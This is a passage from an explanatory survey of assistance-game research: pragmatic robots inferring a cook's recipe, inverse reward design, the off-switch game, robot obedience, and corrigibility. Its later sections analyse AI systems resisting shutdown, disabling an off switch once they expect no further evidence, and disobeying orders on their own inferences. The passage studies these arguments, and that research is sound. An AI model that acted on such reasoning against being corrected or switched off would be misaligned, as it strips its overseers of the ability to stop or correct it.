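The update does this separately for each state and recipe. With ten recipes and four actions, it compares four actions ten times instead of trying about a million rules. The planner then chooses only among the robot's six actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the update reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

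They timed both methods on a two-ingredient cooking game in which each player adds one unit of an ingredient, or nothing, at each step.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

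With a third ingredient, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The modified update also works for people who make mistakes. To allow for a noisily rational cook, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over her possible actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The planner still requires those probabilities, and they must depend on how good each action is for her, given what the robot will do afterwards.

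For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the update into planners that estimate values by simulation. In a game with four recipes and four ingredients, the right meal is worth 1 and anything else 0. After 30,000 simulations, the improved planner averaged 0.63 and the standard one 0.43, so even the improved planner was still far from reliable.

### What remains hard

The modified update makes it unnecessary to list the cook's rules, but planning with beliefs is still computationally hard. Fisac and colleagues note that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient general solution. Fern and colleagues proved that their simpler problem, where the user isn't a player, is in the same class even when every action has a predictable effect.

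This is a worst-case result. The proof relies on a user whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help, and most people aren't like that. Fern and colleagues also studied an easier setting, where help never does harm and a competent user always accepts it when it is useful. In that setting, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. If a user is equally likely to want any of eight dishes, the assistant misses at most three chances to help on average. The setting doesn't cover a robot that might purée the wrong tomatoes, because its help can do harm.

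Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe exact solutions as too slow to compute while a robot is operating, except in special cases such as games where one informative move reveals the human's goal. Planners that can handle very many objectives have to approximate the solution.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the assistance game with many rounds. In each round the players face a new objective, the human acts once and the assistant replies once. Even with only ten objectives, four human actions and six replies, there are 4¹⁰ × 6⁴, or about 1.4 billion, pairs of policies. They found efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such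 game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Particular games may be much easier.

Their results also show how much the lack of a coordinator slows the players down. Without any prior agreement, the average shortfall from the 63% mark is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players first agree on a code that links sequences of human actions to policies for the assistant, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

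In both cases the assistant sees the reward after each round, as if the cook scored every dish, and the human also has to run a learning algorithm. She recalculates the best pair of policies from all the objectives so far and follows her part of it, changing her policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. No cook does this, so how much of the benefit remains depends on what people do unprompted when they know that a machine is learning from them.

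## People who act to inform, and robots that expect it

People act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked people to move across a small grid to one of three goals. Some only had to get there, while others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route made it clearer which goal the person was heading for. People with a partner took that route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people without one.

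In a second experiment, tiles of three colours lay on the way to the goal, and each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. The researchers told people which colours were safe. Those teaching a partner went out of their way to step on several safe colours, and walked back and forth over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but won about as many points. A standard IRL algorithm learned the value of the tiles better from their demonstrations than from the others'. However, the teachers thought another person would be watching, and they never found out what the learner had understood.

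A pedagogic action is one a person chooses partly to inform an observer. An observer who allows for this interprets the action pragmatically. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) found in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* that people do both. In their game, 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays in a simulated room so that a visitor could tell which key opened which door. A model that put each key where it would save the visitor the most walking matched the participants' choices poorly (a correlation of 0.32). A model that also accounted for how clearly each key's position indicated the right door matched them closely (0.95).

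Another 50 people saw the finished rooms and judged what each key opened. In one room the key lay midway between two doors. People favoured door 2, because a helpful designer with a key to door 1 would have used a tray further to the left. Across all the rooms, however, a model that left out the designer's intentions predicted the visitors' answers almost as well (0.91) as one that included them (0.95). Ying and colleagues also tuned both models to the same answers the models were predicting. For both reasons, the evidence that people interpret pragmatically is weaker than the evidence that they act to inform.

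### Four formulas that depend on one another

Fisac and colleagues want a robot to behave like a cook's keen apprentice, who thinks about why the cook does something as well as what she does. In each turn of their four-part solution to the assistance game, the cook sees what the robot is about to do before she chooses her own action, because people can usually predict a robot's movement from how it starts.

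The first part is a rule for how the cook chooses. Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the return the team can expect if the kitchen is in state s, the robot's belief is b, the cook does a_H, the robot does a_R, and she wants recipe θ. Then

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ e^(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The better an action is for the recipe she wants, the more likely she is to choose it, as with the noisily rational evaluator in RLHF. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 and the only alternative is worth 0.5. She picks the better one 60% of the time if β is 1, 73% if β is 2.5 and 88% if β is 5. If β is 0, she chooses at random.

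Q accounts for all the consequences of her action, including its effect on the robot's belief. The model assumes that she can infer this belief from the robot's behavior, and it treats her mistakes about the belief as part of the noise.

The second part is the robot's update after it sees what she did:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

This update is Bayes' rule with the cook's choice rule as the model of the human. The choice rule accounts for her wish to inform the robot, so the update does too.

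The third part is the robot's own choice. It picks the a_R that maximizes

Σ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)

where the sum runs over every recipe and everything the cook might do. The robot doesn't know the recipe, so it takes the action with the best average result, weighting each recipe by its belief and each of her actions by how likely it is.

The last part says what Q is:

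Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × average of Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)

This is a Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. The average is over the possible next states s′ and the cook's next action a_H′, and a_R′ is the robot's best action when its belief is b′.

These formulas are circular, because the value of waiting to the cook depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on how likely she was to wait under each recipe. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, a set of values and beliefs that satisfies all the formulas at once. They work backwards from the last step of the meal, finding a fixed point at each step.

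### When waiting means soup

In ChefWorld, the simulated kitchen of Fisac and colleagues, a cook wants soup while the robot thinks she probably wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot, which uses standard IRL, interprets her actions as if she thought it already knew the recipe, and fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so she must want soup because she waited instead. The cook acts the same way with both robots, but only the pragmatic one finishes the soup.

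The calculation is easier to follow when each of them has only one move left. The tomatoes are chopped, the bread is toasted and there is no spinach yet. The cook can chop spinach or wait. If she waits, the robot can purée the tomatoes, which completes the soup, or chop spinach, which completes the salad. The right dinner is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Let β be 5, and let the robot initially assign a 20% probability to the cook wanting soup.

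Suppose the robot will purée the tomatoes if she waits. A cook who wants soup then gets 1 for waiting and 0 for chopping spinach, so she waits with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. A cook who wants salad waits only 0.7% of the time. When the robot sees her wait, it calculates:

soup: 0.2 × 0.993 = 0.199

salad: 0.8 × 0.007 = 0.006

new probability of soup: 0.199 / (0.199 + 0.006) ≈ 0.97

At 97% it is right to purée the tomatoes, as we supposed it would, so this is a fixed point.

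If β is 1, the same supposition fails. A cook who wants soup would wait 73% of the time and one who wants salad 27%, so waiting would raise the probability of soup to only 40%, and the robot should chop spinach. A signal is useful only if people send it reliably enough to outweigh what the robot already believes.

The results depend on β in the same way in a larger game, with four recipes that the robot considers equally likely at first. The percentages are how often the cook and the robot make the right meal.

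| Simulated cook | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

Fisac and colleagues computed these figures without human participants, for cooks who follow the choice rule exactly and a robot that knows the rule and the value of β. The comparison also changes both players at once, because the cook in the IRL column ignores what the robot might learn from her. It therefore can't separate the cook's contribution to the improvement from the robot's.

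Malik and colleagues separated the two in a similar simulated game, with four recipes and three ingredients. They trained four robots and paired each with four kinds of cook. Some of the cooks made mistakes, and some of the robots expected mistakes.

| Simulated cook | Pragmatic robot | Pragmatic robot that expects mistakes | Literal robot | Literal robot that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
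| Teaches, never errs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, sometimes errs | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, never errs | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, sometimes errs | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain in this game came from the cook's teaching. Pragmatic interpretation made little difference when she didn't teach, and when she did, a literal robot that expected no mistakes did as well as the pragmatic ones. In the ChefWorld example, by contrast, her actions stayed the same and the robot's interpretation determined which dinner they made. How much a robot gains from being pragmatic therefore depends on the task.

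### Codes that nobody agreed on

The kitchen with one move left has another fixed point. Suppose the robot will chop spinach if the cook waits. Whatever she does, she gets 0 if she wants soup and 1 if she wants salad. She has no reason to prefer either action, so the robot learns nothing from her waiting. Its belief that she wants soup stays at 20%, so it is right to chop spinach. They always make salad, which is the right dinner 80% of the time instead of 99%, and neither can improve on this by changing strategy alone.

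A planner that found both solutions could pick the better one, as it could with the natural and reverse codes for paperclips and staples. But some codes are equally good. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Swapping the colours works just as well if both players do it, so nothing in the mathematics favours the obvious code.

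The right interpretation of an action such as waiting also varies from task to task, so a robot can't learn it once and for all. In a game by Malik and colleagues where the cook wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, waiting shows that the cook wants the sandwich, because a cook who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

People often settle on the same solution without discussing it. Two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time might both choose noon. Economists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need some account of focal points to work well with people, but they don't supply one.

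One way to get a natural code is to start from what actions would mean if nobody were teaching, then add a small amount of reasoning about teaching. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* for software that works out a program from a user's examples. They warn that two artificial agents trained together tend to develop efficient codes that people can't understand.

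A row of four cells illustrates the method. A user has in mind an unbroken line of filled cells and tells the software that cells 2 and 3 are filled. The line could be 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 or 1–4, and a literal listener gives each a probability of 25%. The pragmatic listener considers which examples an informative user would have chosen for each line. It ranks 2–3 first, at 31%, because those cells mark its two ends. The improvement is modest, but the user doesn't have to learn an arbitrary code to get it.

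### The most a literal robot can infer

A literal robot can fail even when the code is obvious and the person makes no mistakes, as it did in the block-building example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, where the person and the robot each had one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If b is the robot's initial belief in A and she places her block at the side, its new belief is

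b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this gives 0.33, as before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise it, because the side is a perfectly rational choice for both shapes. The same thing happens whenever every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another. If k actions are best for the true goal and m for its only rival, the highest belief a literal robot can reach after one such action is

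m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

The ceiling is higher if the rival goal leaves the person more actions to choose from. With b = 0.2, k = 1 and m = 10, the ceiling is 0.71, because someone with the rival goal would have chosen that particular action only a tenth of the time.

This ceiling applies to a single move. If the person could make the same kind of choice again, the literal robot's belief in A would rise from 0.33 to 0.5, and one more such choice would raise it to 0.67. In the example, the robot gets no further choices to learn from, because its own block completes the shape.

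### One round of reasoning

Their method for getting past the ceiling, called Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, has the robot imagine three simpler players before it acts:

1. a person who pursues her goal as if she were alone
2. a literal robot that interprets her actions on that basis, and responds in a noisily rational way
3. a person who knows how the literal robot responds, and chooses the action that gives the best result

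The real robot then interprets what it sees as the action of the person in step 3.

Suppose a correctly placed block is worth 1 and a misplaced one −1, with b = 0.2 as before and β = 1 for the imagined robot. If the person places her block at the side, the imagined robot places its own at the side 34% of the time and on top 66% of the time. If she places hers on top, it becomes certain of B, but it still places a second block on top by mistake 12% of the time. Her choices are then worth:

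| Her goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 |
| Shape B | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

Her best choice is to use the side if she wants A and the top if she wants B. The real robot expects this, so a block at the side makes it certain that she wants A, however unlikely that seemed before.

Her choice of position is informative only because the imagined robot makes mistakes. If it always took its best action, it would build B whatever she did, and she would have no reason to prefer one position to the other.

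The robot's certainty also depends on the person always taking her best action, even when it is only slightly better than the others. With the values in the table, a robot that assumes β = 1 for the person would give A a probability of 0.31 after seeing a block at the side, no better than a literal robot would do. With β = 5 the probability is 0.71, and with β = 10 it is 0.95. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that if b is below one third, the required β grows exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. Nobody has measured which values of β fit real people building shapes with a robot.

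Their algorithm does the same calculation for any number of goals, and checks whether the answer can be trusted:

1. For each action the person could take, work out what a literal robot would then believe and how it would respond.
2. For each goal, list the actions that would serve the person best, given those responses.
3. Stop if any action is on the lists of two goals, because it would be ambiguous.
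4. Stop if any listed action prevents the team from doing as well as it could if the robot had known the goal from the start.
5. Otherwise, interpret each listed action as a sign of its goal.

The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With four goals, five human actions and six robot actions, there are 120 combinations. The coordinator in the original solution would have to consider 5⁴ × 6 = 3,750 instructions at every step.

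Games that pass both checks are called action-separable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in these games, if both players are perfectly rational, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the rest of the task. Further levels of reasoning, such as having the person anticipate the pragmatic robot, would not improve the policies.

Many games don't meet the required conditions. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so a cook with four actions can't signal ten recipes in one move. Signaling must also not reduce the person's reward, but in the game with paperclips and staples, a person who slightly prefers staples has to give up 0.02 in reward to signal that preference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games with ambiguous signals to future work, and they tested the algorithm only on simulated block-building.

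### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can go wrong if the person never meant to inform it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement but is unsure about the grass. It watches someone take the pavement. A person who doesn't mind the grass and isn't teaching would take each route half the time, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

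A robot that starts out 50% sure that the grass is off limits becomes 67% sure if it is literal and 100% sure if it is pragmatic. If the person is a teacher, the literal robot is right but less sure than it should be. But the pragmatic robot may be wrongly certain that the grass is off limits if the person isn't a teacher and has no objection to the grass.

They prove that this imbalance is general. Write U(human, robot) for how well a pair does. In any game where both players share the same reward,

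U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pragmatic)

The proof needs one fact for each inequality. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for someone who teaches. A person teaches because it gets better results with a literal robot than not teaching would. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who doesn't teach.

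Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice, but its advantage in the middle of the ranking comes partly from having a better teacher. A pragmatic robot is better for users who teach and a literal one is better for the rest, so a designer choosing for a given group needs to know, besides the ranking, how many of each there are and how much is at stake.

To work this out in the block-building example, suppose 20% of people want shape A, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes. The literal robot always builds B. The pragmatic robot builds A whenever it sees a block at the side, including the half of cases where someone who wants B put it there by chance.

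| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone teaches | 80% correct | 100% correct |
| Nobody teaches | 80% correct | 60% correct |

The pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of the people teach. If only 1% of people want shape A, it does better only if about 98% of them teach, because far more people want B and the robot can misunderstand them.

### Tests with people's own demonstrations

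Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on demonstrations that real people gave in the tile experiment of Ho and colleagues. The robots had to guess which of eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were.

Unexpectedly, even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot used a standard cognitive model of teaching, with settings chosen to fit these demonstrations. It did better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed that model exactly, so the problem must be that real teachers differ from the model.

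One difference is that some people who were asked to teach didn't teach the way the model assumes. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so this explains only part of the result. They couldn't identify what else real teachers were doing differently.

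A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture guessed no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can even lead to worse inferences.

Their proof uses a small made-up dataset, which we can translate into cooking. Three cooks want soup; two start with tomatoes and one with bread. Six want salad; two start with bread and four with spinach. In an accurate model, a third of each group starts with bread, so a robot that initially considers both recipes equally likely learns nothing from seeing a cook start with bread. With a less accurate model, in which two thirds of salad cooks start with bread, the robot favours salad, which is right for two of the three cooks who started with bread. The less accurate model does better because its error compensates for the robot's mistaken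 assumption that the recipes were equally likely, when salad was twice as popular.

### The reply, and what is still open

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that pragmatic robots give people more control, even if their model of the person is inaccurate. If a literal robot strongly expects shape B, a person who wants A can do nothing to get it. A pragmatic robot is easier to correct because her actions affect what it does.

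This is consistent with the theorem, which also holds for the block-building game, but it adds something the theorem leaves out. Both robots in the 20% example started with an accurate belief about what people want. Suppose instead that half of people want A, but the robots still believe 20% do. The literal robot builds the right shape for 50% of people. The pragmatic robot does so for 75% even if nobody teaches, and for everyone if everybody teaches.

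The choice therefore depends on which of the robot's assumptions is more likely to be wrong. A bad initial belief about the goal does more harm to a literal robot, while a bad model of how people teach does more harm to a pragmatic one. The pragmatic robot can also lose its advantage if people often make mistakes, because a misplaced block can lead it to infer the wrong shape. Neither paper measures these errors in the same group of people, so which robot is better in general remains an open question.

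People may also adapt to a pragmatic robot if they can see how it interprets them. Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to communicate grid patterns to two simulated robots, one literal and one pragmatic. After each symbol a person placed, the robot showed its best guess at the whole pattern. People communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic robot. The teachers in the tile experiment had no such feedback, so they could not notice a misunderstanding and change their approach. This may be why the two studies reached different results.

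Malik and colleagues compared the robots in a pilot study with 12 people, who cooked with a virtual robot. Success rates were similar with two, three or four possible recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. But the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and ten had a technical background, so the study can't show how often ordinary users would teach a robot without being asked.

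## How uncertainty about the objective makes a machine accept correction

The reward function a user gives a robot is evidence about what she wants. A robot that takes the function literally has nothing more to learn from her, but one that treats it as evidence can infer what she would have written if she had thought of the robot's current situation. It also has a reason to let her stop it, as long as it believes she may know something it doesn't.

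### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths rather than grass where it can. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only these kinds of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which her function didn't account for, and if it takes the function literally, it may drive straight in.

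Alice could have hated the idea of driving through lava and still have written the same function, because on her maps it would have made no difference. The robot's model of her allows for this. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a proxy if the proxy produces behaviour she likes on the training maps:

P(proxy | θ) ∝ e^(β × J_θ(proxy))

Here θ is her true objective, and J_θ(proxy) is the return, scored by θ, of a robot that follows the proxy on those maps. β sets how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about θ. Computing this belief exactly requires considering every proxy she might have written, and there are usually too many. One shortcut is to pretend that she gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces, and to run IRL on them.

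Suppose the robot considers two objectives that differ only in the penalty for driving through lava, which is 0 in one and 20 in the other. No training map contains lava, so Alice's proxy is equally likely under both, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. An objective that rewards grass over dirt becomes much less likely, because the driving her proxy produces on those maps would score badly under it. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass but still unsure about lava. This can happen even if Alice had no way to include lava in her proxy, because, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out, the objectives a robot considers need not be the same as the proxies a designer can write.

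Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the route through the lava has a time penalty of 4 and the way round has a penalty of 8. If the robot gives a 10% probability to the objective under which lava is harmful and adds a penalty of 20, the expected penalty for the lava route is 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6, so the robot drives through. The average of several reward functions is another reward function, and a robot that maximizes the average acts as if it were certain of that one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of objectives from its belief and plan for the worst of them. In the worst case the lava route has a penalty of 24, so the robot goes round.

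They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In one version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no predefined category for lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence drove into lava less often than those that took it literally. Both kinds did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

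A program stood in for Alice throughout, so the results don't show how well the model fits the mistakes that real designers make. The method also works only if the objectives the robot considers include one close to the true objective. And a robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would do better to ask the designer.

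### The off-switch game

The simplest way for a machine to ask is to propose an action and let the person forbid it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that is considering one action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but only she knows the action's value.

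Suppose a kitchen robot is deciding whether to pour away a pan of old stock. There is a 70% chance that the cook has finished with the stock, in which case pouring it away is worth 10 to her because she gets a clean pan. There is a 30% chance that she is saving it for soup, in which case pouring it away is worth −15.

act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5

wait, if she never makes mistakes: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

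Waiting gains 4.5, the expected harm she prevents (0.3 × 15). The robot has no reason to stop her from using the switch, because she uses it only when pouring would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability both to the action being good for her and to its being bad.

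The argument depends on why the robot shuts down. If lightning cut its power 30% of the time, whatever it was doing, waiting in a storm would be worth 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, and the robot should act before the storm arrives. A robot that believed the cook switched it off just as randomly would also act before she could intervene.

She may also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

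0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−15) × e = 7 − 11.5e

This stays above 2.5 until e reaches about 0.39. A more confident robot puts up with fewer mistakes.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
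| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about its objective gains nothing by waiting for a human's approval, even if the human never errs, and loses something if the human does. Ignoring the human is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But a car that is certain about the wrong objective would also ignore an adult who tried to switch it off.

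Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the paper also considers a noisily rational human. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c

where c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she has reasons.

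Making a robot very unsure of its objective can make it more obedient, but it also makes the robot disregard what it knows. In simulations where a robot received a noisy reading of its user's preferences, it was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the reading warranted. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful to the user. The loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from, because a robot that is unsure about everything doesn't know which action to propose.

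### When obedience costs the user

A robot that always obeys can't do better than its user's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that infers its user's preferences from her orders and does what it thinks she would want. If she gives the best order 80% of the time, the obedient robot does the best thing 80% of the time. A robot that has learned her preferences perfectly does the best thing every time, which means disobeying one order in five. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the user is perfectly rational.

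In the simulations, with ten possible actions at each step, the robot that inferred people's preferences earned more reward than the obedient one, and it obeyed less and less as it learned. People who made more mistakes eventually benefited more from the inferring robot, but the benefit took longer to appear because their orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

These results assume that the robot's model of the user is accurate. Suppose a cook tells her robot to chop the onions by hand because the blender would wake the baby. A robot that thinks she cares only about speed and taste will treat the order as a mistake and use the blender. In the simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features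 were more obedient than necessary but still did well. A designer who is unsure what matters to the user should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of possible objectives is incomplete. Nearly any sensible order is the best one for some objective, so a complete list should explain almost every order the robot receives. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders. For each order, it found the objective that best explained that order alone and checked whether that objective would have led it to obey. If too many orders failed the test, the robot assumed that its list was missing something and kept obeying. In simulations, this recovered some of the performance lost to missing features and reduced performance very little when none were missing. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide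 for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

### When the robot's model is wrong

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist one. Soares and colleagues proposed this definition in 2015, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes it. A corrigible system should shut down on request, without trying to prevent or provoke the request. Any agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too.

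The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes uncertainty about the objective as one of three ways to make an agent accept correction. The other two are to adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown, and to build an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen. Uncertainty goes further because it gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch working, but only if the agent interprets its user correctly.

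Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that one wrong sign in how some robots value an action can make the average result for users negative. The action is worth 2 − 52θ to the user, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she either gains 2 or loses 50. A safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign in place of the minus and values the first action at 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot always takes that action. The 5% of users who have a faulty robot and for whom θ is 1 therefore lose 50. Even if everyone else gained the maximum of 2, the average result would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

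An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can decide whether to obey it. The robot may correctly infer from her instruction to shut down that θ is 1. But its formula then values the action at 54, which strengthens its preference for acting over shutting down.

If engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the user can order the safe alternative and switch off any robot that disobeys. Working robots bring her 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot finds a way to avoid hearing the command. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes the working robots shut down as well. A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but not if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

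The proofs by Milli and colleagues and in *The Off-Switch Game* assume that the robot's belief is correct given the evidence, so they don't cover these robots. Milli's test with the first ten orders catches some wrong models, but Carey replies that the same faulty software runs the test. A robot that can't tell two actions apart will score its predictions of its user as perfect even when it does the wrong one.

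Carey's cases are invented, so they don't show how common such errors would be. But people need an off switch most when something else has already failed, so it is a weakness if the switch works only when the rest of the software is correct. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and that the robot has no reason to remove. The robot's uncertainty could still prevent ordinary mistakes, with the module as a backup for the others.

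### A robot that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. "The Off-Switch Game" notes that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. If the kitchen robot can find out whether the cook needs the stock by reading her messages, it pours the stock away only when that is right, which is worth 7. Waiting for a cook who errs 10% of the time is worth only 5.85.

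*Fully updated deference*, an article on LessWrong, develops this into a general objection. An uncertain AI has a reason to defer to people while they know more than it does about its objective. But it can do better by watching them until it has learned all it can, and then it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

No harm follows if the AI ends up with the right objective, but a faulty learning rule could leave it with the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is sure it should fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only about people's favourite colour. It may listen to people while it is unsure of the colour, but once they say "red", it has nothing more to learn from them.

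Making an AI believe that watching people will never settle what its objective is could backfire as a way to keep it deferential. If the AI thinks it can learn nothing about the objective from what people do, it may see no reason to defer when they reach for the off switch.

The blog Astral Codex Ten published an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Russell answered that an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the right one a probability of zero. Until it is certain, he said, it will act cautiously and ask permission. It should also ask before carrying out a plan to stay switched on and keep observing, unless the plan is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case nobody needs to worry.

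Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop asking about its objective before it is certain of it. It stops when it expects no more useful evidence, then maximizes the average of the objectives it still considers possible, which amounts to a fixed objective, as in the lava example. He thinks that every learning rule anyone can now write down would leave that average far from what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later supported his objection by proving that agents that only maximize expected reward aren't guaranteed to be corrigible when their proxy gives positive scores to some catastrophic states.

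Russell also argued that small errors would be tolerable, because if the AI's objective is off by 0.1%, meaning that people still get 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they are probably much better off than without the AI. This is right, but it defines the size of an error by how much utility people lose. Two reward functions can look almost alike and still differ greatly in this respect, as when a household robot's proxy omits only the cleaning. The disagreement is therefore about whether a learning rule can go wrong in a way that later evidence doesn't correct. Carey's sign error is one example, and Russell's answer would require designers to rule out all such errors.

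### When the user sees less than the robot

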